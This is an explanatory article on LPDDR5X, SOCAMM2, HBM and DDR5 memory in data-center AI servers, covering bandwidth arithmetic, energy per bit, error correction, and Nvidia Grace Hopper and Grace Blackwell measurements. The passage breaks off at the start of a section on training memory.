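# LPDDR5X and SOCAMM Memory in Data-Center AI Servers

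## Memory in an AI server: HBM, LPDDR5X and DDR5

LPDDR5X (low-power double data rate 5X) is memory designed for phones and laptops, where low power draw extends battery life. In the 2020s, servers that train and run AI models began using it too. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, solders it beside its server CPUs, the general-purpose chips that manage each machine. Memory makers now also offer it on a small replaceable module, SOCAMM2. AI servers use LPDDR5X alongside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the AI processor, usually a graphics processor (GPU). Most other servers use DDR5, which comes on long plug-in modules.

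HBM, LPDDR5X and DDR5 are all types of dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. A DRAM cell stores a bit in a tiny capacitor, which holds an electric charge for a 1 and none for a 0, and a transistor controls access to it. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026), a paper on error correction, describes modern DRAM chips with billions of these capacitors, each holding a charge on the scale of femtocoulombs. The memory is called dynamic because the charge leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second. The data are lost when the power goes off. Manufacturers make the cells on thin rectangles of silicon called dies and measure a die's capacity in gigabits (Gb). Eight gigabits make one gigabyte (GB), so a 32 Gb die holds 4 GB.

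### Capacity and bandwidth

A memory's capacity is how much data it holds, and its bandwidth is how much data it can deliver per second. Engineers can raise one without the other, and sometimes have to trade one for the other. Anjam, Yarlagadda and colleagues compared two servers with the same type of 72-core processor in *LPDDR for General-Purpose and AI Workloads in Large-Scale Data Center Deployments*, a 2026 white paper from Meta and the memory maker Micron. One server had 512 GB of LPDDR5X per processor and a bandwidth of 384 GB/s; the other had 256 GB and 512 GB/s. The larger memory had lower bandwidth because its designers had connected more dies to the same wires, and every extra die adds an electrical load that limits how fast the wires can carry signals.

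The server with more memory had two to three times the throughput on a data-analysis workload, which overflowed the smaller memory and spilled onto disk. The other server, which had faster memory, performed 11% better on a task that copies data into batches for an AI processor.

Language models need both memory capacity and bandwidth. They need capacity to hold the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. In *MemExplorer*, a study of memory for AI inference chips, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the cache alone can exceed 50 GB in long tasks where a model uses tools. The speed of writing depends largely on bandwidth, because the processor must read the weights from memory again for each new piece of text.

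### How to calculate bandwidth

The formula is short:

bandwidth in GB/s = interface width in bits × data rate per pin in Gb/s ÷ 8

The width is the number of data pins that work in parallel. Each pin carries one bit at a time, and dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Data sheets often give the rate in megatransfers per second (MT/s), where 5,600 MT/s means 5.6 Gb/s per pin.

| Memory | Width | Rate per pin | Bandwidth |
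|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 2,048 bits | 8 Gb/s | 2,048 GB/s |
| One 128-bit group of LPDDR5X | 128 bits | 9.6 Gb/s | 153.6 GB/s |
| One DDR5-5600 channel | 64 bits | 5.6 Gb/s | 44.8 GB/s |

The HBM4 figures come from the standard that JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, announced in April 2025. For LPDDR5X, the chip-design company Cadence gets the same total by adding up four 32-bit packages, each providing about 38 GB/s. The DDR5 result matches the 358 gigabits per second that *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives for one module.

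An LPDDR5X pin is faster than an HBM4 pin, but HBM4 has 16 times as many data pins as the LPDDR5X group and therefore about 13 times the bandwidth. It has about 46 times the bandwidth of DDR5. That gap will narrow a little, since AMD's *A Look Ahead* (2026) projects that coming DDR5 modules will pass 8,000 MT/s and that a faster variant, the MRDIMM, will reach 12,800 MT/s. Even at 12,800 MT/s, one 64-bit channel carries only 102.4 GB/s, so matching one HBM4 stack would take 20 channels.

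Products can also be faster than the JEDEC standard. Wu and colleagues list Nvidia's Rubin GPU with 288 GB of HBM4 and up to 22 TB/s of bandwidth. If that capacity comes from eight 36 GB stacks, each pin must carry about 10.7 Gb/s to reach that bandwidth, a third more than the standard's 8 Gb/s.

A processor needs about 31 milliseconds to read all of a 64 GB HBM4 stack, the largest in the standard, and 1.7 seconds to read 256 GB of LPDDR5X through a 128-bit interface. The LPDDR5X time is fine for data that the processor needs occasionally, but very slow for weights that it needs for every word.

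### How each type attaches to the processor

HBM can have its extra pins only because it sits so close to the processor. Manufacturers stack DRAM dies and connect them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), tiny vertical conductors that run through the dies. A logic die below the DRAM handles traffic with the processor. The stack and the processor sit side by side in one package, typically on an interposer, a shared slab of silicon that carries the fine wiring between them. Lapedus's *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies* describes stacks of 8, 12 or more dies, and the HBM4 standard allows up to 16.

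Dayo and colleagues give the spacing between contacts under an HBM stack as about 36 micrometres, compared with 730 micrometres between the solder bumps in a DDR connection. On a square grid, roughly 400 HBM contacts fit in the space needed for one DDR bump.

HBM capacity is limited because the stacks must sit beside the processor die, which has only so much edge. Wu and colleagues calculate that at most four HBM4 stacks fit. Chipmaking machines can print a die of at most about 26 by 33 millimetres, and designers usually reserve two edges for memory, which gives at most 66 millimetres. Each stack needs about 15 millimetres. Four of the tallest stacks hold 256 GB, and a designer who wants more HBM has to put several processor dies in the package. A server CPU with eight of the largest LPDDR5X modules reaches 2 TB, according to Cadence.

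LPDDR5X sits outside the processor's package or at its edge. Manufacturers have traditionally soldered it to the circuit board near the processor. Micron's 2025 technical brief, *The role of low-power (LP) memory in data center workloads*, describes an Nvidia board with 32 memory controllers, each with its own 16-bit channel, for a total width of 512 bits. The DDR5 server in the brief has the same total width, but far fewer and wider channels. Narrow channels help when a program accesses many small, scattered pieces of data, since each channel can work on a different request.

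DDR5 comes on modules that stand upright in slots, so a technician can replace them. Servers have relied on this for decades. The drawback is that signals travel a longer path, through a connector and across the board. Each module has 288 pins for data, commands and power. Dayo and colleagues argue that circuit boards have little room for more modules or pins, so most further growth in DDR5 bandwidth has to come from driving each wire faster.

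### Energy per bit

Sending a bit means charging or discharging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy. Dayo and colleagues estimate about 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit for an HBM-type connection and about 10 for a DDR-type one. The difference comes partly from wire length and partly from pin count. With fewer pins, each pin has to signal faster, and fast signalling circuits use more energy per bit.

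LPDDR5X saves energy mainly by running at low voltage. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to about a quarter. The data connections of its direct predecessor, LPDDR5, run at 0.5 or even 0.35 volts, according to the chip-design company Synopsys. Short soldered wires help make such weak signals readable. Because this type of memory was developed for phones, it can also enter deep sleep when idle and slow its clock when there is little to do.

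Micron's brief has the most direct comparison with DDR5. Its engineers ran a memory test with equal reads and writes on an Nvidia Grace Hopper system with LPDDR5X and on an Intel server with DDR5. The LPDDR5X drew 19.9 watts while moving 293 GB/s, and the DDR5 drew 86.5 watts while moving 215 GB/s, so LPDDR5X used about 8.5 picojoules per bit and DDR5 about 50. The ratio deserves some caution because the LPDDR5X wattage came from Nvidia's power model, the DDR5 wattage came from performance counters, and Micron sells LPDDR5X. Micron's later paper with Meta puts LPDDR5X at "approximately one-third" of DDR5's power, a smaller saving than the 77% in the brief. Still, there is little doubt that LPDDR5X uses less power. Measured power for the whole server was 29 to 34% lower with LPDDR5X, and Micron attributes 40% of that difference to the memory.

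According to figures from Wu and colleagues, LPDDR5X takes more energy to read than HBM but draws far less background power. They give about 5 picojoules to read a bit from LPDDR5X, 3 from HBM3E (the generation before HBM4) and 2.2 from HBM4. Background power is about 8 milliwatts per gigabyte for LPDDR5X and 50 to 100 for HBM. At those rates, a terabyte of LPDDR5X would draw about 8 watts even when no data is being read, and a terabyte of HBM would draw 50 to 100 watts.

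But *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), whose power model is based on experiments with real HBM2 chips, estimates 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules for an HBM4 read. This is almost three times the MemExplorer figure and higher than MemExplorer's value for LPDDR5X. Estimates differ in how much of the chip's internal work they include, so only those made with the same method can be safely compared.

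### What LPDDR5X lacks for server use

Data-center operators, unlike phone makers, expect to replace failed memory chips. When memory is soldered, one bad chip can force an operator to replace the whole board. SOCAMM2 addresses this by putting LPDDR5X on a removable module. JEDEC planned for the module to keep the full 9.6 Gb/s per pin where the board's wiring allows.

Error protection is harder to add. Servers store check bits with their data, and the memory controller uses this error-correcting code (ECC) to detect and repair errors. A DDR5 server module has additional chips and pins to carry eight check bits for every 32 bits of data. It also spreads each piece of data over several chips, so with a suitable code the server can keep running after an entire chip fails. Kim and colleagues explain that neither LPDDR nor HBM can survive such a failure, because a single device supplies the whole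 channel and all of the channel's data is lost when it fails.

LPDDR5X also has no separate pins for check bits, so the controller has to store them among the ordinary data. Lockwood gives the example of Nvidia's Grace CPU, which Nvidia advertises with 480 GB of memory. The board physically holds 512 GB, but 16 of every 256 bits go to error correction. Bandwidth appears to shrink in the same proportion. At 6.4 Gb/s each, 512 pins would give 409.6 GB/s, but Micron lists a peak of 384 GB/s, which is exactly one-sixteenth less.

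*Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's engineers first hoped to use LPDDR5 without ECC on the company's own AI chip, the MTIA 2i. The chip mostly ranks posts and advertisements, and an occasional wrong bit might not matter in such statistical predictions. But 24% of an initial 1,700 servers showed memory errors, usually on one card per server. When the team injected errors, some single flipped bits corrupted the model's output. Meta then switched ECC on, which reduced throughput by 10 to 15%.

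AMD, which sells server CPUs that use DDR5 and plans to release one that uses LPDDR5X in 2027, thinks that even the improved modules are less reliable than DDR5. It expects them to suit mainly operators whose software can tolerate hardware faults. Large AI companies are plausibly among these operators.

### What counts as "stacked" memory

Both HBM and LPDDR5X packages can contain stacked dies, so stacking does not set HBM apart. TechInsights' *Samsung K4K6E165YE D1b 16Gb LPDDR5X Process Analysis* covers a package of eight LPDDR5X dies from a Vivo smartphone. HotHardware's *Micron Unveils First-Ever 256GB LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 For Huge Memory Capacity Gains* describes Micron server packages with sixteen 32 Gb dies each, or 64 GB. The largest HBM4 stack in JEDEC's standard also has sixteen 32 Gb dies, for the same 64 GB.

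LPDDR and HBM packages connect their stacked dies differently. LPDDR makers usually run fine wires from the edges of the dies to the base of the package. The edges have room for few wires, but enough for the package's 32 data pins. HBM uses through-silicon vias (TSVs), which pass through the dies and can support 2,048 data pins. Two packages with the same number of dies and capacity can therefore differ more than fiftyfold in bandwidth. A rule about "stacked DRAM" would cover the memory in ordinary phones unless it also specified vertical connections through the silicon.

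HBM is more reliably defined as DRAM dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon and placed beside a processor in the same package. This definition excludes phone memory but includes SPHBM4, a variant for which JEDEC said in December 2025 that it had nearly finished a standard. SPHBM4 has neither a silicon interposer nor a very wide interface, so HBM can't be defined by either feature. It puts the same DRAM dies as HBM4 on a new base die, which can sit on a cheaper organic substrate. It has 512 data signals instead of 2,048 and runs each four times as fast, for the same total bandwidth.

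### Why memory interests the designers of AI agreements

An agreement to limit AI needs something physical that inspectors can count, and HBM looks like a good candidate because few companies make it and nearly all the leading AI chips use it. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary in favour of tighter export controls, says that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce 97% of HBM wafers and that every major AI chip maker, including Huawei, uses HBM. Some AI chips do without it, such as Meta's MTIA 2i and Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, which relies on memory built into the processor chip. Factories make HBM stacks separately and join them to the processor later, so a government can restrict the stacks themselves, as the United States did for sales to China in December 2024. The same three companies make LPDDR5X for servers, but they also sell it for phones, so an inspector who counted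 it at the factory would learn little about how much was going into AI.

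## 2021 to 2025: LPDDR5X soldered beside Nvidia's Grace CPU

Nvidia announced Grace, its first data-center CPU, on April 12, 2021. Until then it had sold GPUs for servers whose CPUs mostly came from Intel or AMD. Grace uses processor cores designed by Arm, whose designs run nearly all smartphones, and LPDDR5X, a type of memory also used in phones. Nvidia (2021) promised ten times the performance of the fastest servers of the day on the largest AI and scientific workloads. The first customers were the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Unveils Grace*, reported that Nvidia was designing the chip for large neural networks and expected products using it in 2023.

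According to HEXUS, the tenfold speed-up was for training language models with more than a trillion parameters. The baseline was Nvidia's own DGX, a server with x86 CPUs, the kind Intel and AMD make. Models of that size don't fit in a GPU's HBM, so the GPU has to fetch data from the CPU's memory. In a DGX, that data crossed PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for add-in cards. Nvidia wanted faster CPU memory and a faster link to the GPU. TweakTown's *NVIDIA announces Grace* listed planned speeds of 500 GB/s for the LPDDR5X and 900 GB/s for the link.

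Nvidia supplied the Grace CPU on boards it calls superchips. Grace Hopper (GH200) joins one Grace CPU to one Hopper GPU. The Grace CPU Superchip, introduced in March 2022 (Nvidia, 2022), joins two Grace CPUs and has no GPU. Grace Blackwell (GB200), announced in 2024, joins one Grace CPU to two Blackwell GPUs. All three use NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip), a link that lets the processors read and write each other's memory directly.

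### Why Nvidia chose LPDDR5X

In August 2022 Evans, in *NVIDIA Grace*, a talk at the chip-design conference Hot Chips, compared LPDDR5X with the alternatives. Power and cost are relative to LPDDR5X:

| | HBM2e, 4 stacks | DDR5, 8 channels | LPDDR5X, 32 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 64 GB | up to 4 TB | up to 512 GB |
| Bandwidth | up to 1.8 TB/s | up to 358 GB/s | up to 546 GB/s |
| Power per GB/s | 1 | 8 | 1 |
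| Cost per GB | more than 3 | 1 | 1 |

LPDDR5X was about as cheap as DDR5 and used one-eighth the power for the same bandwidth, though DDR5 offered the most capacity. HBM2e, the HBM generation of the time, was fast and efficient, but it cost more than three times as much per gigabyte, and four stacks held only 64 GB, one-eighth as much as LPDDR5X. In its description of the Grace CPU Superchip, Nvidia also says that power saved on memory can go to the CPU cores, and that the small memory packages allow twice the density of a design with plug-in modules.

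Nvidia's GH200 datasheet of March 2025 gives a second figure, putting the memory's power at one-fifth that of traditional DDR. This roughly agrees with the one-eighth figure, which is per unit of bandwidth. LPDDR5X has about 1.5 times the bandwidth of DDR5, so its total power comes to about a fifth of DDR5's. Evans gave no measurements for the power figures. In Micron's test, DDR5 used about six times as much energy per bit as LPDDR5X, so Nvidia's factor of eight looks somewhat high, but LPDDR5X clearly uses less energy.

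In the comparison, DDR5 had eight times the capacity of LPDDR5X. The Next Platform's *Nvidia's Grace-Hopper Hybrid Systems Bring Huge Memory To Bear* pointed this out, but on capacity Nvidia's written description mentions only the advantage over HBM2e. LPDDR5X's bandwidth advantage depends on which DDR5 server it is compared with. Eight channels of DDR5-5600 give 358 GB/s, but twelve would give 538 GB/s, almost as much as Evans listed for Grace.

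For Nvidia's purpose, 512 GB was probably enough. Evans used the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. Running it takes 175 GB at one byte per parameter. Training it takes more than 2.5 TB, or about 14 bytes per parameter, because training also has to store gradients (the corrections to each weight) and the running averages that guide them. Holding 2.5 TB would take 27 GPUs with 96 GB of HBM each, but only five if each also had 512 GB of CPU memory. Evans estimated a smaller, fourfold reduction in the number of GPUs.

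### What soldering costs the operator

Nvidia mounts the LPDDR5X beside the CPU on the same board and calls this arrangement "co-packaged". GH200 buyers have to choose 120, 240 or 480 GB when they order and can't add more later. With DDR5, they could fill half the slots at first and buy more modules as their needs grew.

The other problem with soldered memory is repair. Nvidia's datasheet for the Grace CPU Superchip (2023) describes a "novel provisioning and error-detection technique" that removes the need to service the memory. Provisioning presumably means spare memory that the system can switch to when part of a chip fails. If a fault exceeds what the spares and error correction can handle, the operator loses the board and a working CPU and, on Grace Hopper, a working GPU that costs far more than the memory. Nvidia's GH200 datasheet gives no failure rates, so it's hard to say how often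 this happens.

### How much memory each superchip has

Nvidia's first description of Grace Hopper, from 2022, gave up to 512 GB of LPDDR5X at up to 546 GB/s, and HBM3 at 3 TB/s. The products differ. These are the figures in the 2025 GH200 datasheet, which also covers a version with two superchips, the GH200 NVL2:

| Superchip | LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X bandwidth | HBM | HBM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
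| GH200, largest CPU memory | 480 GB | up to 384 GB/s | 96 GB HBM3 or 144 GB HBM3e | up to 4 or 4.9 TB/s |
| GH200, smaller CPU memory | 120 or 240 GB | up to 512 GB/s | same | same |
| GH200 NVL2, largest CPU memory | 960 GB | up to 768 GB/s | up to 288 GB HBM3e | up to 9.8 TB/s |
| GH200 NVL2, smaller CPU memory | 240 or 480 GB | up to 1,024 GB/s | same | same |

The Grace CPU Superchip, which has no HBM, supports up to 960 GB of LPDDR5X and up to 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Its two CPUs and their memory together draw up to 500 watts.

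Grace uses one-sixteenth of its memory bandwidth for error correction, which reduces it from 546 to 512 GB/s. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (Wang, Mahar et al., 2024) lists a GH200's memory as eight units of 60 GB, which is consistent with eight 64 GB packages that each use 4 GB for check bits.

The 480 GB version is slower because it has more dies on the same wires, the trade-off that Meta and Micron found in their servers. Micron lists its GH200 test system at 6.4 Gb/s per pin, below the 8.53 Gb/s needed for 546 GB/s, with four ranks (groups of dies that take turns on each channel). The version with the most memory therefore has a quarter less bandwidth. The product name doesn't show which version a machine has, so several published measurements are hard to interpret. ServeTheHome warned readers about the "wild variances" behind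 the name GH200.

Grace Blackwell keeps the same CPU but pairs it with two GPUs. *NVIDIA Grace CPU*, an unofficial reference page from 2026, lists 480 GB of LPDDR5X and 384 GB of HBM3e for GB200. Each GPU has twice as much HBM as the first Hopper version, but its share of CPU memory is half as large, at 240 GB instead of 480 GB. GB300, the 2025 successor, also pairs one CPU with two GPUs, with more HBM on each GPU. Nvidia originally planned to put GB300's LPDDR5X on replaceable SOCAMM modules.

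### How a GPU reads the CPU's memory

Programs use virtual addresses, and the operating system keeps a page table that maps each block of these addresses (a page) to physical memory. In a server with a GPU on PCIe, the CPU and the GPU have separate page tables. When a program reserves memory in the ordinary way, the GPU's table may have no entry for it, and the GPU gets an error if it tries to read that memory. Engineers have long worked around this by copying data to the GPU beforehand or by using software that catches the error and moves the whole page.

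On Grace Hopper the two processors share one page table, which sits in the CPU's memory. Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC*, describe what happens when the GPU reads data that lies in LPDDR5X:

1. A thread on the GPU requests a virtual address. The GPU checks its caches, the small fast memories on the chip, and finds no copy of the data.
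2. The GPU looks for the address in its translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent translations. If the translation is there, the GPU goes straight to step 4.
3. If it isn't, the GPU sends a translation request over NVLink-C2C. A unit in the Grace CPU, the System Memory Management Unit, looks up the address in the page table and returns the physical location.
4. The GPU sends a read request for that location over the link.
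5. Grace reads one cache line from LPDDR5X and sends it back. A cache line is the smallest amount that a cache handles, 64 bytes on the CPU's side and 128 bytes on the GPU's.
6. The GPU puts the line in its cache, and the thread continues.

The small transfer size matters most for scattered reads. Grace's pages are 4 or 64 KB, and a 64 KB page contains 512 GPU cache lines. A program that needs one number from each page can now fetch a single line, whereas the older method moved the whole page.

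Sometimes a program has reserved an address but not yet used it, so the page table lists no physical memory for it. When a thread first accesses the address, the operating system assigns memory in LPDDR5X if the thread runs on the CPU and in HBM if it runs on the GPU. Data can move later. The GPU counts its accesses to each region of CPU memory and notifies the driver when the count reaches a threshold, which is 256 by default. The driver then decides whether to move the pages into HBM.

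Hopper appears to keep data from LPDDR5X in its small first-level caches but not in its 52 MB second-level cache, which does hold data from HBM. If so, a GPU that returns to a large block of CPU memory has to fetch it over the link again. Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this caching behavior by timing repeated reads from buffers of growing size in *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems*.

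NVLink-C2C carries at most 450 GB/s each way. Each chip has ten links, each link has nine data signals, and each signal carries 40 Gb/s, for a total of 3,600 Gb/s (Khalilov et al.). Nvidia usually advertises 900 GB/s, the total for both directions, which is seven times the bandwidth of a 16-lane PCIe 5 connection. Nvidia puts the energy at 1.3 picojoules per bit, so a full 450 GB/s stream uses less than 5 watts.

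The size of the memory determines whether the link or the memory limits the GPU. The 120 and 240 GB versions can supply 512 GB/s, more than the link can carry in one direction. The 480 GB version can supply only 384 GB/s, which is less than the link can carry.

### Measurements on Grace Hopper

Most of the published tests use STREAM, a standard benchmark that runs four simple operations on arrays too large for any cache. The best-known operation, the triad, multiplies one array by a constant, adds a second and stores the result in a third. Schieffer and colleagues ran STREAM on a single GH200. *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (Li, Wang and Liu, 2025) reports STREAM results from both the CPU and the GPU of a GH200 with 120 GB of LPDDR5X. Khalilov and colleagues wrote their own tests for the Swiss supercomputer Alps, where each superchip also had 120 GB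 available, and averaged ten runs after a warm-up. *What 2x GH200 delivers*, a 2026 blog post by the owner of a workstation with two superchips, adds results for the 480 GB version.

| Test | LPDDR5X size | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU on LPDDR5X, STREAM | 480 GB, as described | 486 GB/s | Schieffer and colleagues |
| CPU on LPDDR5X, STREAM | 120 GB | 418–446 GB/s | Li and colleagues |
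| CPU on LPDDR5X, STREAM triad | 480 GB | 348 GB/s | *What 2x GH200 delivers* |
| GPU on LPDDR5X, STREAM | 120 GB | 465–475 GB/s | Li and colleagues |
| GPU on LPDDR5X, reads only | 120 GB | about 420 GB/s | Khalilov and colleagues |
| CPU on HBM, STREAM | 120 GB | 142–146 GB/s | Li and colleagues |
| CPU on HBM, reads only | 120 GB | about 240 GB/s | Khalilov and colleagues |
| GPU on HBM, STREAM | 120 GB | 3,365–3,680 GB/s | Li and colleagues |

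Schieffer and colleagues report 486 GB/s for a machine with 480 GB of LPDDR5X, but Nvidia rates that size at no more than 384 GB/s. The workstation with 480 GB per CPU reached 348 GB/s, or 91% of the rating. Its owner suspected that the larger memory was why it fell short of the 410 to 486 GB/s in Nvidia's tuning guide. A smaller memory than Schieffer and colleagues describe would explain their result. However, their CPU-to-GPU copy speed of 375 GB/s suggests that the machine did have 480 GB, because it is close to the workstation's 377 to 380 GB/s and below the 416 GB/s that Khalilov and colleagues measured with 120 GB. The contradiction remains, so 486 GB/s is safest as an upper figure for a Grace with 120 or 240 GB, and about 350 GB/s is the better estimate for one with 480 GB.

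Li and colleagues' GPU result of 475 GB/s exceeds the 450 GB/s that the link can carry in one direction because STREAM counts reads and writes together, and they travel in opposite directions. Two-thirds of the triad's traffic is reads, so the link carried about 316 GB/s towards the GPU and 158 GB/s back. The limit was the LPDDR5X, which reached 93% of its 512 GB/s rating. When Khalilov and colleagues tested reads alone, the GPU reached 93% of the link's 450 GB/s. Nvidia's simulations before the chip existed had shown the same pattern, with 429 GB/s for reads and 506 GB/s for a mixture of reads and writes.

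Bandwidth is much lower in the opposite direction, from the CPU to HBM. Li and colleagues measured about 140 GB/s and Khalilov and colleagues about 240 GB/s, on machines with the same memory sizes. The difference may come partly from the tests, since one mixes reads with writes and the other only reads, and partly from different software. The CPU used only a third to a half of the link's bandwidth in these tests. This matters less for AI than for scientific programs that leave much of their work on the CPU, because in AI the GPU does most of the reading.

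Khalilov and colleagues measured latency, the delay before the first data arrive, with a pointer chase, in which each memory location contains the address of the next, so the processor can't start a read until the previous one has finished. Latency was the same for a GPU reading LPDDR5X and a CPU reading HBM. The CPU's low bandwidth must therefore come from something other than the delay on the link, perhaps from how many requests the CPU can keep in progress at once.

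Khalilov and colleagues also measured how slower memory affects matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. They used one Hopper GPU to multiply two 4 GB matrices of 16-bit numbers. The GPU performed 612 trillion operations per second with both matrices in HBM, fewer than 60 trillion with either one in LPDDR5X, and 36 trillion with both in LPDDR5X. The loss was smaller with 32-bit numbers, at about half the speed when one matrix was in LPDDR5X, because the GPU calculates more slowly in that format and needs data less quickly. The loss was also less severe in their tests with whole language models than in tests that only move data.

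A GPU reads LPDDR5X on another superchip more slowly than the LPDDR5X on its own. Nvidia's Extended GPU Memory feature sends these requests over NVLink, the link between GPUs, and then over the other superchip's NVLink-C2C. Nvidia gives 450 GB/s for this path in systems with its switches. Alps has no such switches, and each GPU splits its NVLink connections among three neighbours, which leaves 150 GB/s for each. A GPU there copied data from a neighbour's LPDDR5X into its own HBM at 84 GB/s. The two superchips in the workstation have no NVLink between their GPUs, and data from the far CPU arrived at 133 GB/s. On both systems, a GPU gets the full speed of LPDDR5X only from the memory on its own superchip.

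### Grace Blackwell: the October 2026 measurements

In October 2026, Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran published detailed measurements of the next generation, GB200, in *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks*. They ran the same small tests on GB200 and GH200. Their GB200 machine had two superchips with four GPUs in all, but they used only one GPU to keep traffic between GPUs from affecting the results. They report medians from 25 runs of each main test on GB200 and 30 on GH200.

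| Test | GH200 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU on its HBM, 1 GB triad | 3,165 GB/s | 3,963 GB/s |
| GPU on CPU memory, 1 GB triad | 345 GB/s | 304 GB/s |
| Copy, CPU to GPU | 130 GB/s | 211 GB/s |
| Copy, GPU to CPU | 67 GB/s | 193 GB/s |
| Prefetch, CPU to GPU | 42 GB/s | 115 GB/s |
| Prefetch, GPU to CPU | 18 GB/s | 75 GB/s |

From GH200 to GB200, HBM became 25% faster, but the GPU's direct access to CPU memory became 12% slower. In this test, LPDDR5X gave the GPU 11% of the HBM's bandwidth on GH200 and 7.7% on GB200. Graddon and colleagues could not isolate the cause. The GB200 machine may have had a larger and therefore slower LPDDR5X. However, their GH200 result is close to the 332 to 338 GB/s that the workstation owner measured for GPU access to the 480 GB version, so their GH200 machine may have had the larger memory too. If both machines did, the drop must have another cause, such as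 the link or the way the chips keep their caches consistent.

The real gap between HBM and LPDDR5X bandwidth is probably wider. Nvidia advertises up to 8 TB/s for the HBM of each Blackwell GPU, and the triad reached only half of that. The GH200 result for HBM, 3,165 GB/s, is also lower than the 3,680 GB/s that Li and colleagues measured with a triad on the same type of GPU. For a program that made full use of Blackwell's HBM, the LPDDR5X would be about 26 times slower instead of 13.

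Measured copy speed improved on GB200, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The GH200 baseline of 130 GB/s is about a third of the 375 to 416 GB/s recorded for that superchip in three other sets of measurements. Copy speed depends heavily on how a program reserves the memory it copies from, which may explain the gap. These figures therefore don't establish that GB200 copies faster than a well-tuned GH200.

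#### Managed memory

Nvidia's programming tools also offer managed memory, which a program can treat as one pool while the software moves pages between LPDDR5X and HBM. Graddon and colleagues tested it with a 256 MB block on GB200. When the GPU first used data that the CPU had written, it got only 14 GB/s, because it had to wait while the software mapped and moved each page. With a prefetch, an instruction to move the pages in advance, the GPU reached 4,606 GB/s. It reached 4,582 GB/s with data placed in HBM manually, so managed memory was no slower once the pages had arrived.

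Hints to the software helped much less than moving the data. Marking the GPU as the preferred location left the speed at 14 GB/s. Hinting that the GPU would access the data raised it to 272 GB/s, roughly the speed of reading LPDDR5X in place.

Scattered access made everything slower. When the program used only every 1,024th number, useful bandwidth was 68 GB/s even for data already in HBM, because most of each transfer was wasted. For data the GPU was accessing for the first time, it was 0.01 GB/s.

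#### When the data don't fit in HBM

Graddon and colleagues then increased the managed data until it exceeded the GPU's memory of about 185 GB. The GPU kept its full speed of about 4,700 GB/s when the data took up to 90% of that size. At 105%, the speed fell to 2,385 GB/s with prefetching and 2,722 GB/s for data that the GPU had used before. At 125%, the speeds were 968 and 1,214 GB/s.

Their formula for access time helps to explain so steep a fall:

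time = (data in HBM ÷ HBM bandwidth) + (data in CPU memory ÷ CPU-memory bandwidth)

At 125% of HBM capacity, a fifth of the data is in LPDDR5X. With 4,700 GB/s for the data in HBM and 304 GB/s for the rest, the formula gives an average of about 1,210 GB/s, very close to the 1,214 GB/s measured for reused data. The fifth in LPDDR5X takes almost 80% of the time. At 105%, the formula gives about 2,780 GB/s, again close to the measurement.

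On GH200 the same calculation gives about 1,200 GB/s at 125%, but the measured speeds were 424 and 453 GB/s. Moving pages back and forth must have taken far longer there. GB200 seems to have removed most of that extra delay, which helps a program that needs slightly more memory than its GPU has, but reading the overflow is still slow.

#### When copying pays

In the last group of tests, the CPU updated 1 GB of data and the GPU then read through it between 1 and 32 times. With one pass, reading in place took 60.2 milliseconds and copying to HBM first took 60.5, both including the CPU's work. With 32 passes, reading in place took 219 milliseconds and copying first took 73. Managed memory without prefetching was the slowest in both cases, at 272 and 284 milliseconds.

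Graddon and colleagues describe each method with a fixed cost and a cost per pass:

total time = fixed cost + number of passes × cost per pass

For copying, the fixed cost is 60.07 milliseconds and each pass adds 0.415. For reading in place, the fixed cost is 55.09 milliseconds and each pass adds 5.119. The two methods break even where the extra fixed cost of copying equals what it saves:

(60.07 − 55.09) ÷ (5.119 − 0.415) ≈ 1.06 passes

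So copying is fastest from the second pass onwards. The researchers set the fixed overheads from the one-pass results, then predicted how long the longer runs would take for blocks from 16 MB to 1 GB. Their predictions had a median error of 0.4%, and they correctly identified the fastest method in all 20 cases.

These results suggest that sharing an address space does not make HBM and LPDDR5X one large GPU memory, although Nvidia encourages that idea by advertising their combined capacity as "up to 624GB of fast-access memory" for GH200. The GPU can use all of it, and the location hardly matters for data that it reads once. But a language model rereads its weights for every new piece of text, so the weights should be in HBM if they fit. Any left in LPDDR5X slow the GPU down each time it needs them.

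The October tests left one of the GB200's two GPUs idle. Both GPUs draw on the same LPDDR5X, so the limit would be tighter with both at work. Even if that memory ran at 512 GB/s, the highest rating for any single Grace, two GPUs reading at once could get no more than 256 GB/s each. At the 384 GB/s of the 480 GB GH200, they would get at most 192 GB/s each.

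## 2024 to 2026: Experiments in training and running models from the CPU's memory

Data that a GPU rereads constantly should stay in HBM, but some of what it stores during training sits unused most of the time. Programmers can keep that data in the CPU's memory and move it to the GPU when needed, which is called offloading. Offloading is older than Grace, but transfers over PCIe often left the GPU idle. Superchips let researchers try it with a much faster link between the CPU and GPU and several hundred gigabytes of LPDDR5X.

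### Where training memory goes

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software works backwards through the model to calculate a gradient for every parameter (another word for weight). A program called an optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared.

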